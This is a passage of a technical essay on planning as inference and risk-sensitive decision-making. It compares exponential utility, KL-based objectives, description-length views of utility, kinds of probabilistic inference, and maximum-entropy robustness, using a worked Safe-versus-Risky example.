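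Under the assumption, adding a constant Δ to every prize never changes which of two lotteries the agent prefers. The utility of v + Δ, as a function of v, therefore represents the same preferences as the utility of v. By the uniqueness theorem, it must be a positive multiple of that utility plus a constant. This holds for every Δ only if the utility function is linear or exponential.

An agent whose utility is the square of its total reward must keep track of its past rewards to decide what to do next. If it has collected nothing so far, it takes Risky, because the expected utility of 0.3 × 4² = 4.8 is higher than Safe's 2² = 4. If it has already collected 10, it takes Safe, because the utility of 12² = 144 is higher than Risky's expected utility of 0.3 × 14² + 0.7 × 10² = 128.8. An agent with exponential utility can ignore its past rewards, because they multiply the utility of every option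 by the same factor.

This is also what makes step-by-step planning possible. Howard and Matheson write the exponent as −γ times the reward, so a positive γ means aversion to risk and γ = −β for the agents considered here. With positive β and n steps left, the highest expected utility from state i satisfies

uᵢ(n) = max over actions of Σ p(j|i, a) × exp(βr) × uⱼ(n − 1)

where j runs over the next states. At β = 1, the logarithm of the sum is the optimistic backup, r + log E[exp V]. Conditioning on success therefore treats chance exactly as a risk-seeking controller of Howard and Matheson's kind would. The difference is in the treatment of the agent's own actions, where their controller takes the maximum and the conditioned planner averages exp(Q) over the default policy.

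In a task that never ends, the certain equivalent grows at a steady rate per step, (1/β) log λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries p(j|i) exp(βr). Suppose an agent receives 4 in each lucky round and 0 in each unlucky one, and half of all rounds are lucky in the long run. If the rounds are independent, the rate at β = 1 is 3.33. If each round instead has a 90% chance of matching the one before, the rate rises to 3.89. For a risk-averse agent with γ = 1, the same change lowers the rate from 0.68 to 0.11. The average reward is 2 per round in every case, but the certain equivalents also depend on the spread of the total reward, which increases when lucky and unlucky rounds come in long runs.

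One way to make a planner cautious is to give failure the exponential probability. If each step fails independently with probability exp(−rₜ), and the task succeeds when at least one step succeeds, the chance of success is 1 − exp(−R). This is a risk-averse utility function with γ = 1. Safe succeeds with probability 0.86 and Risky with probability 0.29. Making β negative in the reward-weighted distribution would not make the planner cautious, because it would then favour low rewards. Fu and colleagues raised the choice between success "at every step" and "at least once" as a question about what users want, but it can also determine the agent's attitude to risk.

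### Jeffrey desirability and the normalising constant

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory in which an agent assigns both probabilities and desirabilities to propositions, including propositions about its own acts. The *Jeffrey desirability* of a proposition is the average utility of the possibilities in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities. It measures how welcome the news would be that the proposition is true. If A and B cannot both be true, Jeffrey desirability obeys an averaging rule:

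des(A or B) = [P(A) × des(A) + P(B) × des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The normalising constant follows this rule. Let Z(A) be the prior average of exp(βR) over the trajectories in which A is true. At β = 1, Z is 7.39 for Safe and 17.08 for Risky. The default policy gives each act a probability of one half, so Z for "Safe or Risky" is the average of these values, 12.23, which is the normalising constant for the whole problem. Todorov's linear equation applies the same rule to the possible next states, with an extra factor for the cost of the current state. His desirability is therefore a Jeffrey desirability for an agent whose utility is exp(−total state cost) and whose probabilities are those of the passive dynamics.

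Log Z does not follow the rule. For Risky, log Z is 4 if the gamble pays and 0 if it does not, so the rule would give 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 0 = 1.2, but the actual value is 2.84. Log Z is always at least as high as the rule would require, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. It ranks acts in the same order as Z, and dividing it by β gives a certainty equivalent, but it is not the expectation of any utility function on trajectories.

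Z also connects Jeffrey desirability to conditioning on success. For any proposition A,

p\*(A) / p(A) = Z(A) / Z

Conditioning on success raises the probability of an action A exactly when A's Jeffrey desirability is above average. Risky's desirability is 17.08 and the average is 12.23, so conditioning on success multiplies Risky's probability by 17.08 / 12.23 = 1.40, raising it from 0.50 to 0.70.

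### Treating the weights as a target

Now suppose that the exponential defines a target distribution over outcomes,

P\*(w) = exp(U(w)) / Z

where w is an outcome and Z is the sum of exp(U(w)) over all outcomes. There is no prior and no success variable. The agent knows that each act leads to some distribution Q over outcomes, and it wants an act whose Q suits the target. "Suits" could mean several things, and they do not all lead to the same choices:

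- **Average log-probability.** The agent maximises the average of log P\*(w) under Q. Since log P\*(w) = U(w) − log Z, this average equals the expected utility minus a constant, so the agent maximises expected utility exactly.
- **Divergence from the target.** The agent minimises KL(Q||P\*), which equals log Z minus the expected utility minus the entropy of Q. It maximises expected utility plus a bonus for unpredictable outcomes.
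- **Matching.** The agent minimises KL(P\*||Q). The average now runs over the target, so the agent looks for an act that would often produce each of the outcomes that the target makes common.

Two commenters disagreed about this in an online discussion of Alexander's post on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose theory describes preferences as probabilities. The one who called Z meaningless proposed the target above and wrote that maximising expected log-probability under it is the same as maximising expected utility. The critic replied with a counterexample. There are two states of the world, with utilities of 0.001 and 0. One act leads to the better state with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.5. The target is almost even, giving the better state a probability of 0.50025. The results are:

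| Quantity | Act with 0.99 | Act with 0.5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility (maximise) | 0.00099 | 0.00050 | 0.99 |
| Average log P\* under Q (maximise) | −0.6927 | −0.6931 | 0.99 |
| KL(Q\|\|P\*) (minimise) | 0.637 | below 0.000001 | 0.5 |
| KL(P\*\|\|Q) (minimise) | 1.613 | below 0.000001 | 0.5 |

The original claim is right if we average under Q, as the first two rows confirm. The critic had averaged log Q under P\*, which gives −2.31 for the first act and −0.69 for the second and amounts to matching. The critic acknowledged that swapping the two distributions would favour the first act, but objected that people don't normally do inference this way. Statisticians do average a model's log-probability over the data when they fit it, but P\* is a target rather than data. The outcomes an agent will experience come from its act, so an average under Q describes its prospects. The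 agent may have no act that would produce P\*.

The critic also pointed out that multiplying utility by a positive number changes the target, even though it leaves von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences unchanged. An agent that uses the average log-probability still makes the same choices, because the new average is still a positive multiple of expected utility plus a constant. The other agents' choices can change. As the gap between the two utilities grows, an agent that minimises KL(Q||P\*) switches to the first act once the gap exceeds 1.30, and an agent that matches switches at about 1.75.

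Even then, under matching, an act that led to the better state for certain would be infinitely bad, because it would never produce another outcome that has nonzero probability under the target.

The same problem arises with Safe and Risky. At β = 1, the target probabilities of rewards 0, 2 and 4 are 0.016, 0.117 and 0.867. Safe never produces 0 or 4, and Risky never produces 2, so KL(P\*||Q) is infinite for both and matching cannot rank them. If the agent can randomise between the acts, it matches the target best by taking Risky 88% of the time.

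An agent that minimises KL(Q||P\*) compares 2β for Safe with 1.2β + 0.611 for Risky, where 0.611 is the entropy of the gamble. It takes Risky when β is below 0.764 and Safe when β is above. An agent that maximises its probability of success with an exponential link does nearly the opposite, taking Safe below 0.424 and Risky above. At β = 0.5 both take Risky, the first because its objective rewards entropy and the second because the exponential gives large rewards disproportionate weight. At β = 1 the first takes Safe and the second takes Risky.

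The bonus for unpredictability arises only if the target leaves out the gamble's odds. The reward-weighted distribution over trajectories includes them, so they cancel when an agent with fixed dynamics minimises its divergence from that distribution, as in Levine's derivation. Always taking Safe and always taking Risky then have the same divergence from an even default policy, log 2, so the one with the higher expected reward scores better at any β. In the online discussion, the first commenter conceded that the simple formula favours acts that generate entropy, and suggested exponentiating the expected utility of a sequence of actions instead. This gives Safe a weight of exp(2) and Risky a weight of exp(1.2), for a 31% chance of choosing Risky, the same as Levine's backup with fixed dynamics.

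*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) draws the corresponding distinction for agents that act on uncertain observations. It calls the average log-probability an "evidence" objective and KL(Q||P\*) a "divergence" objective, and traces most objectives in reinforcement learning to bounds on the first. If a target has two separate peaks and the agent can produce any distribution, maximising the average log-probability puts all the probability on the higher peak, while minimising the divergence reproduces both peaks. When the agent must learn about hidden states, the entropy bonus in the divergence objective also leads it to prefer informative observations. Expected free energy, the objective in Friston's theory, also includes a preference for informative observations.

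### Utility as description length

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, derives the average log-probability from the theory of codes. An efficient code gives short descriptions to common outcomes and long ones to rare outcomes. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". If a code is designed for the distribution P\*, the ideal length for an outcome w is −log₂ P\*(w) bits. Wentworth's argument starts from an agent with utility function U:

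1. Multiply U by any positive number α and define P\*(w) as exp(αU(w)) divided by the sum of these exponentials.
2. Design a code for P\*. The description of w then has a length of (log Z − αU(w)) / log 2 bits, so outcomes with higher utility have shorter descriptions.
3. The average length under an act's distribution Q is a constant minus a positive multiple of expected utility. Minimising the average description length is therefore the same as maximising expected utility.

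At α = 1, the code for Safe and Risky uses 0.21 bits to describe a reward of 4, 3.09 bits for 2 and 5.98 bits for 0. Safe needs 3.09 bits and Risky needs an average of 0.3 × 0.21 + 0.7 × 5.98 = 4.25 bits, so the agent chooses Safe, which has the shorter average code length. A different α would change the code lengths, but the agent would still choose Safe.

Wentworth illustrates this with building a house, an example from Flint's *Ground of Optimization*. If a code gives short descriptions to worlds that contain a house, then turning lumber into a house shortens the description of the world. The average description length, in bits, is the entropy of Q plus KL(Q||P\*). Wentworth infers from this that an agent is trying to make the world both more predictable and more like the target. If the entropy is fixed, the agent can be seen as making the world look as much like P\* as possible.

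That last step requires every act to have the same entropy, and Safe and Risky do not. Wentworth solves this by enlarging the description of the world so that the gamble runs, and its result is recorded, whether or not the agent takes it. The gamble then gives each act an entropy of 0.611. If the target does not depend on the record itself, KL(Q||P\*) becomes 2.22 for Safe and 3.02 for Risky, and the gap of 0.8 is exactly the difference in expected utility. A commenter, Edouard Harris, wrote out the construction for the general case, and Wentworth confirmed it. The equivalence is exact, but the divergence now compares the target with a world that includes records the agent does not care about. For the original outcomes, minimising the divergence can still lead to the wrong act.

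Daniel Kokotajlo raised a difficulty about utilities with no upper limit. A paperclip maximiser could always make more paperclips, so the description of any world would have to be longer than the description of some world with more paperclips. But no description can be shorter than zero bits. Sonata Green made this precise for codes made of whole symbols. If a world with n paperclips has a description of length L, each additional paperclip must shorten the description by at least one symbol, which cannot happen more than L times.

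Rohin Shah replied that a higher maximum utility requires a larger world, whose unoptimised states take more bits to describe and so leave more room for shortening. Wentworth replied more formally that when the exponentials have an infinite sum, one can leave them unnormalised and measure each length relative to an infinite constant that is the same for every outcome. Only differences in length are then meaningful, and each extra paperclip shortens the description by the same amount. This preserves the ranking of outcomes, but P\* is no longer a probability distribution, so an agent could not sample from it or match it.

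Another commenter, localdeity, objected to treating optimisation as compression. Suppose the world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and someone dislikes a quarter of them, scattered at random. Naming a state this person likes takes 99.58 bits instead of 100, although the person may care enormously whether they get a state they like or one they dislike. Wentworth accepted the figure and considered it informative, because such preferences are in fact easy to satisfy. He added that utilities have no absolute size, so the utility function alone cannot make the gain large.

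But localdeity also doubted that the number of bits measures difficulty. Ten heavy rocks can fill the top row or the bottom row of a rack of pigeonholes. Both arrangements are equally specific, but filling the top row takes more work. Wentworth answered that energy spent lifting rocks is no longer available to optimise something else, so the calculation must include the rest of the world. This reply defends the equivalence, but it means that the bits saved in one part of the world do not measure how hard the agent had to work there.

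Adele Lopez connected Wentworth's argument to Jeffrey's theory, in which some joint changes to an agent's probabilities and desirabilities leave all its preferences unchanged. The *Jeffrey–Bolker rotation* describes these changes, and Lopez saw it as a way of reinterpreting beliefs as utilities. AlexMennen did not see the connection, because the rotation begins by multiplying the agent's probabilities by its utilities, whereas Wentworth's target does not depend on the agent's beliefs. The objection is correct for P\*(w) ∝ exp(U(w)). It does not apply to the reward-weighted distribution over trajectories, which is a product of a probability, p(τ), and a utility, exp(βR(τ)).

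## Which kind of inference planning is

After weighting the possible trajectories, a planner can add up the weights, find the largest, or combine the two. Researchers have called all of these planning as inference. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) argues that planning is another kind of inference, one that matches none of the usual kinds when outcomes depend on chance.

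Their weights leave out the default policy. The weight of a trajectory is the probability of its states given its actions, times exp(βR). (They write λ for β.) At β = 1, Safe has a weight of 7.39, winning with Risky has 0.3 × 54.60 = 16.38, and losing with Risky has 0.70. The usual kinds of inference treat these weights differently:

- *Marginal inference* adds up all the weights, which gives 24.47. Dividing by this total gives Risky a probability of 0.70, the same as conditioning on success with an even default policy.
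- *Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference* finds the single trajectory with the largest weight. Here it is winning with Risky, at 16.38.
- *Marginal MAP inference* takes each fixed sequence of actions, adds up the weights of everything that chance might do, and picks the sequence with the largest total. Here it picks Risky, at 17.08.

Planning inference finds the best policy instead of the best fixed sequence of actions, so the agent can choose each action after seeing the current state. In the two-action example, the agent makes only one decision and has nothing to react to, so planning and marginal MAP give the same answer.

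According to Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, Attias used MAP inference, while Levine uses MAP for ordinary planning and marginal inference for maximum entropy planning. Conformant SOGBOFA, the runner-up in a 2018 planning competition, approximates marginal MAP. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues consider Toussaint and Storkey's method exact, but would call it planning as learning because it adjusts a policy's parameters instead of making inferences in a fixed model.

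Taking the logarithm of each result and dividing by β gives a value in units of reward:

| Type of inference | Value | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, no prior over actions | (1/β) log of the sum of all weights | 3.197 | 8.624 | infinite |
| Planning | (1/β) log of the highest average of exp(βR) under any policy | 2.838 | 2 | 2 |
| Marginal MAP | (1/β) log of the largest total for a fixed action sequence | 2.838 | 2 | 2 |
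| MAP | (1/β) log of the largest single weight | 2.796 | 2 | 2 |
| Marginal, uniform prior over actions | (1/β) log of the sum of all weights, divided by the number of action sequences | 2.504 | 1.693 | 1.6 |

### One energy term, several entropies

Each of these values is the highest score that any distribution q over trajectories can reach. The score is

(1/β) × [average of log weight under q + entropy term]

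The average of the log weight, with its sign reversed, is the *energy*, and it is the same for every type of inference. Only the entropy term differs. In the table below, H(x|y) is the uncertainty that remains about x, on average, once y is known. N is the number of available actions, and the sums run over the steps of the task:

| Type of inference | Entropy term |
|---|---|
| Marginal, no prior | H(s₁) + Σ H(sₜ₊₁, aₜ \| sₜ) |
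| Planning | H(s₁) + Σ H(sₜ₊₁ \| sₜ, aₜ) |
| Marginal MAP | H(s₁) + Σ [H(sₜ₊₁, aₜ \| sₜ) − H(aₜ)] |
| MAP | 0 |
| Marginal, uniform prior | H(s₁) + Σ [H(sₜ₊₁, aₜ \| sₜ) − log N] |

The planning entropy counts uncertainty about what the environment will do and leaves out uncertainty about what the agent will do. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues derive it as follows:

1. Start from the quantity to be maximised, the log of the average of exp(βR) under a policy π.
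2. For a fixed policy, the identity for log Z turns this into a maximum over q of the average log weight, plus the average of log π(a|s), plus the full entropy of q.
3. The policy appears only in the average of log π(a|s). The best choice is to make π(a|s) equal to q(a|s), and the average is then −H(a|s) at each step.
4. This cancels the part of q's entropy that comes from choosing actions. What remains is the planning entropy, and the optimal q(a|s) is the optimal policy.

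In the two-action example at β = 1, the best q for planning assigns probability 1 to Risky and 96% to the gamble succeeding. Its average log weight is 2.667 and the entropy of the outcome is 0.171, for a total of 2.838. Marginal inference splits q between the actions, 70% to 30%. This lowers the average of the two actions' values to 2.585, but the entropy of the action choice adds 0.612, which no policy could earn as reward, and brings the total to 3.197.

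### Why the values are ordered

Since the energy is the same throughout, comparing two types of inference for the same q only requires comparing their entropies:

- Marginal inference without a prior exceeds planning by H(a|s) at each step, which is never negative.
- Planning exceeds marginal MAP by the *mutual information* between state and action, which measures how much knowing the state tells an observer about the action. It is zero if the agent acts the same way in every state.
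- Marginal MAP exceeds marginal inference with a uniform prior by log N − H(a), which is zero only when q takes all actions equally often.

If one type of inference scores higher than another for every q, its maximum is also higher. This argument doesn't cover MAP and marginal MAP, because marginal MAP can score lower than MAP for some q, although Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues claim it never does. Suppose a fair coin determines a state that stays fixed for two steps, and the agent's action copies it both times. The marginal MAP entropy is then log 2 − 2 log 2, which is below the MAP entropy of zero. The maximum for MAP still never exceeds the maximum for marginal MAP, because a sum of non-negative weights is at least as large as its largest term.

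Either MAP or marginal inference with a uniform prior can give the higher value. If the dynamics are deterministic, MAP, marginal MAP and planning all give the same value, and marginal inference with a uniform prior gives no higher a value. For the robot at the junction with β = 1, the first three give 2, the reward for C, and marginal inference gives 1.108. The equality explains why earlier researchers could use MAP for planning in deterministic environments. Marginal inference also chooses well in these environments if every plan either succeeds or fails outright, because failed plans have zero weight.

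### Recovering expected reward

Leaving out the entropy of actions does not by itself stop the planner from inferring good luck, since its best q at β = 1 still has the gamble succeeding 96% of the time. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026), which extends the method to active inference, says the correction penalises plans that depend on lucky outcomes, but this is true only if β approaches zero or the planner holds the dynamics fixed.

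To see why a small β works, we can rewrite the planning score as

E_q(R) − (1/β) × [KL divergence of q's starting state and dynamics from the true ones]

The penalty for inferring good luck therefore grows as β shrinks:

| β | Chance of a payout in the best q for Risky | Value of Risky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.959 | 2.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.390 | 1.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.308 | 1.22 |
| → 0 | 0.300 | 1.20 |

In the limit, any departure from the true dynamics has an infinite penalty, so q must use the true odds and the score becomes expected reward. The planner then chooses Safe, as it does at any β below 0.424, where exponential utility favours Safe.

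The limiting problem is a *linear program*, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Its variables are the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action there. The constraints require the probability of being in a state to equal the total probability of arriving in it. For Safe and Risky, the program maximises 2y + 1.2x, where the probabilities y and x sum to 1, which gives y = 1.

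MAP also takes Safe in the limit, but it does so because Safe's outcome is certain. MAP values winning with Risky at 4 − 1.204/β, which falls without limit as β shrinks. If winning gave a reward of 1,000 instead of 4, Risky would have an expected reward of 300, but MAP would still take Safe for a small enough β.

### When the agent can react

Planning and marginal MAP differ when a later action should depend on what the agent sees. Suppose the agent can give up 0.1 of reward to learn how the gamble will turn out before it chooses between Safe and Risky. It can then take Risky when the gamble will succeed and Safe otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 2.5, more than the 2 it would get by taking Safe without looking.

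Marginal MAP compares four fixed sequences. As β approaches zero, their values are:

| First action | Then Safe | Then Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Do not look | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Look | 1.9 | 1.1 |

A fixed sequence of actions can't use the information from looking, so looking would only lose 0.1, and marginal MAP takes Safe without looking. At β = 1 the two methods still disagree. Planning looks, for a value of 2.970, while marginal MAP takes Risky without looking, for 2.838. Replanning after each step doesn't solve the problem, because the agent never looks and so never gets any information to react to.

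Marginal MAP undervalues situations where the agent will be able to react to chance events. *Determinization in hindsight*, a shortcut that many planners use, has the opposite error: it overvalues situations where the agent won't be able to react. It draws all the chance events in advance, finds the best plan for each draw and averages the results. In the original two-action problem, where the agent cannot look, this gives 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.6, although the best the agent can do is 2.

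Marginal MAP is also harder to compute. A fixed action has to suit every state the agent might be in at that step, so the planner cannot solve each state separately. The problem is NP-hard even when the model has a tree structure. In an ordinary Markov decision process, however, planning inference can use value iteration, which works backwards, taking the best action in each state and passing its value to the previous step.

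### Tests on problems with many variables

Value iteration becomes impractical when the state consists of many variables. A network of 30 computers, each either working or broken, has about a billion states. For such problems, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues developed *value belief propagation* (VBP), in which each variable repeatedly exchanges messages with the variables it affects or depends on. VBP approximates planning inference by keeping a separate distribution for each small group of variables and requiring them to agree only on each variable they share, and it may not converge.

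The computation needed for a round of messages grows in proportion to the number of variables, but exponentially with how many others each one depends on. With two actions and yes-or-no variables, a variable that depends on two others needs a table of 16 entries, and one that depends on ten needs 4,096. Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, consider it misleading to express the computation in terms of the number of variables alone, because it depends so much on the size of the state space. They also point out that the planning objective is degenerate for this kind of optimisation. VBP avoids this by mixing in a small fraction ε of the marginal entropy, which has the same effect as a bonus for unpredictable actions. With ε = 0.5 and β = 1, a planner facing the original two actions would take Risky 84% of the time instead of always.

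Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues first compared the types of inference on 5,000 small random problems. Each had four time steps, binary variables and a single reward at the end, so the exact answers could be computed. They varied the randomness of the dynamics from none to the maximum, and measured how accurately each method estimated the best achievable value and how good its next action was. When randomness was high, VBP beat the exact versions of MAP, marginal MAP and marginal inference, although it is approximate. When randomness was low, exact MAP and exact marginal MAP beat VBP. The choice of inference therefore mattered more than the quality of the approximation in noisy problems, but less in predictable ones.

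A second test isolated the ability to react. An agent moves among six locations and must be at the goal on the last step. A control knob starts at 5. At that setting, the agent can jump to any location, but the action that reaches the goal depends on where the agent is. At 0, every jump leads to the goal. Turning the knob moves the agent to a random location other than the goal, and so does any attempt to stay at the goal. Finishing at the goal gives a reward of 1 if the knob is at 5 and 0.33 otherwise.

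VBP left the knob unchanged, waited away from the goal and jumped there on the last step, receiving a reward of 1. An idealised version of SOGBOFA spent its first five actions turning the knob down to 0 and received 0.33. This is sensible for a planner that cannot react to its location, because a fixed last jump from a random location would reach the goal only one time in five. Exact MAP averaged about 0.13. Unlike in the Reactivity Maze, the agent always knows where the goal is.

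The third test used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, including elevators, road traffic and a network of failing computers, with ten problems in each. Four domains were nearly deterministic, with less than 5% of the maximum randomness, and VBP was competitive with the best of four existing methods on these. VBP had a clear advantage over SOGBOFA in the other two, Game of Life (18%) and SysAdmin (23%). None of the six domains was as random as the problems where VBP had done best in the first test.

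Some of the settings behind these results were favourable. For each problem, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues ran every method looking four and nine steps ahead and reported the better result. They also rescaled the rewards to a range of 1 and ran VBP with β = 0.3, because it often failed to converge when β was exactly zero. On the reward scale of Safe and Risky, this corresponds to β = 0.075, which is small enough for planning inference to choose Safe.

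### Inferring the policy itself

Tolpin keeps β at 1 and changes what the planner infers. The planner gives each deterministic policy π a weight of exp(J(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected return, and divides by the sum of the weights to get its probability. The probability of an action in a state is the total probability of the policies that choose it there.

This avoids inferred luck because the planner averages over chance before taking the exponential, rather than after, as marginal inference does. Risky then has a probability of 0.31, the same as under Levine's backup with fixed dynamics. Doubling every reward would lower Risky's probability to 0.17 here, but raise it under marginal inference.

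Tolpin's method and Levine's agree when there is a single decision, but they can differ when the agent may return to a state. In Tolpin's example, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The other gives no reward and returns the agent to the start half the time. A policy that always chooses the second action gets no reward however often the agent returns, so Tolpin's method gives the first action a probability of e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73. Under Levine's method, the agent receives an entropy bonus on every visit, which makes returning more attractive and lowers the probability of the first action to 0.55.

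Adding up policies in this way has a side effect. At β = 1, the robot at the junction has four deterministic policies, since even a policy that turns left must specify what to do at the second junction:

| First junction | Second junction | Return | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | B | 0 | 1 |
| Left | C | 0 | 1 |
| Right | B | 1 | 2.72 |
| Right | C | 2 | 7.39 |

The robot turns right with probability 0.835, as before. The policies that choose C at the second junction have a combined probability of 0.693, or 0.731 if we count only policies that reach that junction. A robot that draws each action separately from Tolpin's action probabilities therefore reaches C 58% of the time, compared with 61% for one that draws a whole policy and follows it.

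Listing every policy is rarely possible. A grid of 16 cells with four actions has 4¹⁶ policies, or about 4.3 billion. Tolpin uses a particle method in which a neural network proposes actions and each particle stores its choice in every state it has visited. When two particles take the same action in the same state for the nth time, they move to the same next state. Otherwise, resampling would favour particles that were merely lucky. In a slippery grid with a swamp next to the goal, agents trained with these shared outcomes mostly stepped away from the swamp first, while those trained without them often took the direct route beside it.

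Tolpin compared the method with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that rewards entropy, on grid worlds and three other tasks. In Triangle Tireworld, a car may get a flat tyre and only some places have spares. In Academic Advising, a student who may fail courses must complete a degree. The results below are averages over 25 training runs, with the original rewards and an entropy weight of 1:

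| Task and measure | Inferred policies | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| Blackjack, average return (best possible −0.06) | −0.19 | −0.32 |
| Tireworld 1, success rate | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Tireworld 10, success rate | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Advising 1, average return | −65.3 | −48.6 |
| Advising 2, average return | −98.5 | −106.7 |
| Advising 3, average return | −86.7 | −84.4 |

Neither method consistently outperforms the other, and Tolpin does not claim that one does, since they have different objectives. Their behaviour differs most clearly in the grid worlds. Soft actor-critic often moved towards the walls, where it could add entropy to its choices. The inferred policies avoided this because a policy that always walks into a wall can leave it only by slipping. On the harder advising problems, neither method reliably found a way to finish the degree.

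The results depend on the scale of the rewards. Dividing the rewards by five raised the success rate of the inferred policies from 0.47 to 0.57 on the first Tireworld problem and from 0.22 to 0.30 on the tenth. Under the exact distribution over policies, smaller rewards can only lower the average return, so the improvement suggests that the approximate search worked poorly on a sharply peaked distribution. Tolpin regards the scale as part of the task, because a larger difference in return expresses a stronger preference. A designer who knows only which outcomes are better would have to find the scale another way. The method also needs memory for every state, action and visit it encounters. Extending it to infinitely many actions requires choosing which policies count as equally likely before reward is considered.

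Tolpin's planner scores each policy by its expected return but takes Risky 31% of the time. Tolpin interprets this randomness as uncertainty about what the agent prefers. If the rewards represent the agent's preferences exactly, Safe is better by 0.8, and planning inference with a small β chooses it every time.

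## Sampling a plan or choosing the best one

An agent that maximises expected utility never needs to randomise, because no mixture of actions has a higher expected utility than the best action in it. This also holds for tasks with many steps. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) notes that a Markov decision process whose states the agent can see always has a deterministic optimal policy. Yet planning as inference usually produces a distribution over actions for the agent to sample from. With the dynamics held fixed and β = 1, an agent choosing between Safe and Risky takes Risky 31% of the time and earns 1.75 on average, when it could earn 2 by always taking Safe.

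A designer can make the loss from sampling as small as desired by raising β. If the default policy picks each of n actions equally often, sampling loses at most (log n)/β in expected reward, because a policy that always takes the best action has a KL divergence of log n from the default. For two actions, this bound is 0.69 at β = 1 and 0.07 at β = 10, while the actual losses are 0.25 and 0.0003. Anyone who recommends sampling at a moderate β therefore has to name a benefit that outweighs the lost reward.

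### Paying for deliberation

Sampling a plan may take less effort than finding the best one. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that sees a predator and would be eaten before it could compare every possible escape route. Their agent starts with a prior over actions and has to do work to move away from it.

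They model this work with a single gas molecule in a box at constant temperature. A piston must do work of −kT log p to confine the molecule to a fraction p of the volume. They then derive the same logarithm by assuming that the cost of narrowing the possibilities from a set B to a subset A depends only on P(A|B), rises as P(A|B) falls, and adds up over successive narrowings. Because the probabilities of successive narrowings multiply, the cost must be −(1/β) log P(A|B) for some number β.

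Changing the prior p₀ into a new distribution p then carries an average penalty of KL(p||p₀)/β. If U(a) is the expected reward of action a, the agent maximises the average of U(a) under p minus this penalty. Multiplying this objective by β gives the score in the identity for log Z, with actions in place of trajectories, so the best p(a) is proportional to p₀(a) exp(βU(a)).

With a uniform prior, this is the *softmax* rule. For Safe and Risky at β = 1, it gives the familiar 69% and 31%:

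| Policy | Average reward | Deliberation cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin | 1.60 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Safe 69% of the time | 1.75 | 0.07 | 1.68 |
| Always Safe | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.31 |

An agent that really paid these costs would do better to toss a coin than to work out that Safe is best.

Ortega and Braun also apply the formula to beliefs about chance events. A positive β makes the agent optimistic, a negative β makes it pessimistic, and a β near zero leaves the probabilities unchanged. Levine's backup with fixed dynamics corresponds to a positive β for the agent's own actions and a β of zero for the gamble.

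Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, limits how much deliberation can change the agent's predictions about the next state, instead of penalising the change. The limit is a KL divergence of K nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. If the limit applied to the choice of action, 0.07 nats would be enough for the agent to take Safe 69% of the time, and 0.69 nats for it to take Safe every time.

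*A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) calls the KL divergence a "fundamentally grounded measure" of the cost of acquiring information, but the physics supports a much weaker claim. At room temperature, fixing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work, and nothing in thermodynamics converts joules into reward. Ortega and Braun allow the cost to be in dollars, time or "any arbitrary scale of effort", with a conversion factor that is larger for turning a train around than for moving a molecule. Their axioms fix the logarithmic form of the cost, but someone has to choose or measure its size.

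Even the logarithmic form does not suit every kind of deliberation. A planner that checks plans one at a time needs 1,000 evaluations to be sure of the best of 1,000 plans and a million to be sure of the best of a million, whereas the KL divergence only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8. A planner that has already calculated 2 for Safe and 1.2 for Risky saves nothing by sampling, because the softmax rule needs both numbers too, and comparing them is easier than exponentiating them and drawing a random number. The argument that sampling saves computation works better as a description of an agent that cannot evaluate most of its options than as advice to one that has evaluated them all.

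### Guarding against the worst case

Randomising can also protect an agent from disturbances that arise after it has chosen a policy. Eysenbach and Levine study agents that maximise expected reward plus the entropy of their actions. They prove that this objective equals the lowest average reward the policy could receive if an adversary chose the reward function from a certain set.

Their example has two actions with rewards of 2 and 1, but the expected rewards of Safe and Risky, 2 and 1.2, work the same way. The adversary may replace the rewards r(a) with any r̃(a) for which log Σ exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) is at most ε. Let ε be log 2, the smallest value that allows the original rewards. The adversary does the most damage by subtracting log(π(a)/½) from the reward of each action, where π(a) is the probability that the agent takes it. If the agent always takes Safe, the adversary lowers Safe's reward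 by 0.69, to 1.31. If the agent takes Safe 69% of the time, the adversary can lower Safe's reward by only 0.32 and has to raise Risky's by 0.48, which makes both worth 1.68. These results match the net values in the table above, where the amount subtracted is effort instead of damage.

The theorem about rewards requires a policy that gives every action some probability. In longer tasks the adversary can also look at which states the policy visits and make its largest changes there. Eysenbach and Levine prove a second theorem, about changes to the dynamics, which has stricter conditions:

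- Every reward must be positive, and the entropy of the dynamics must be finite.
- The agent must train on a different, "pessimistic" reward, which is the logarithm of the original reward divided by the number of steps, plus the entropy of the next state.
- The theorem gives a lower bound on worst-case performance, so the policy that maximises the bound may not have the best worst case.
- The set of disturbances it covers grows with the policy's entropy, so a small weight on entropy gives little protection.

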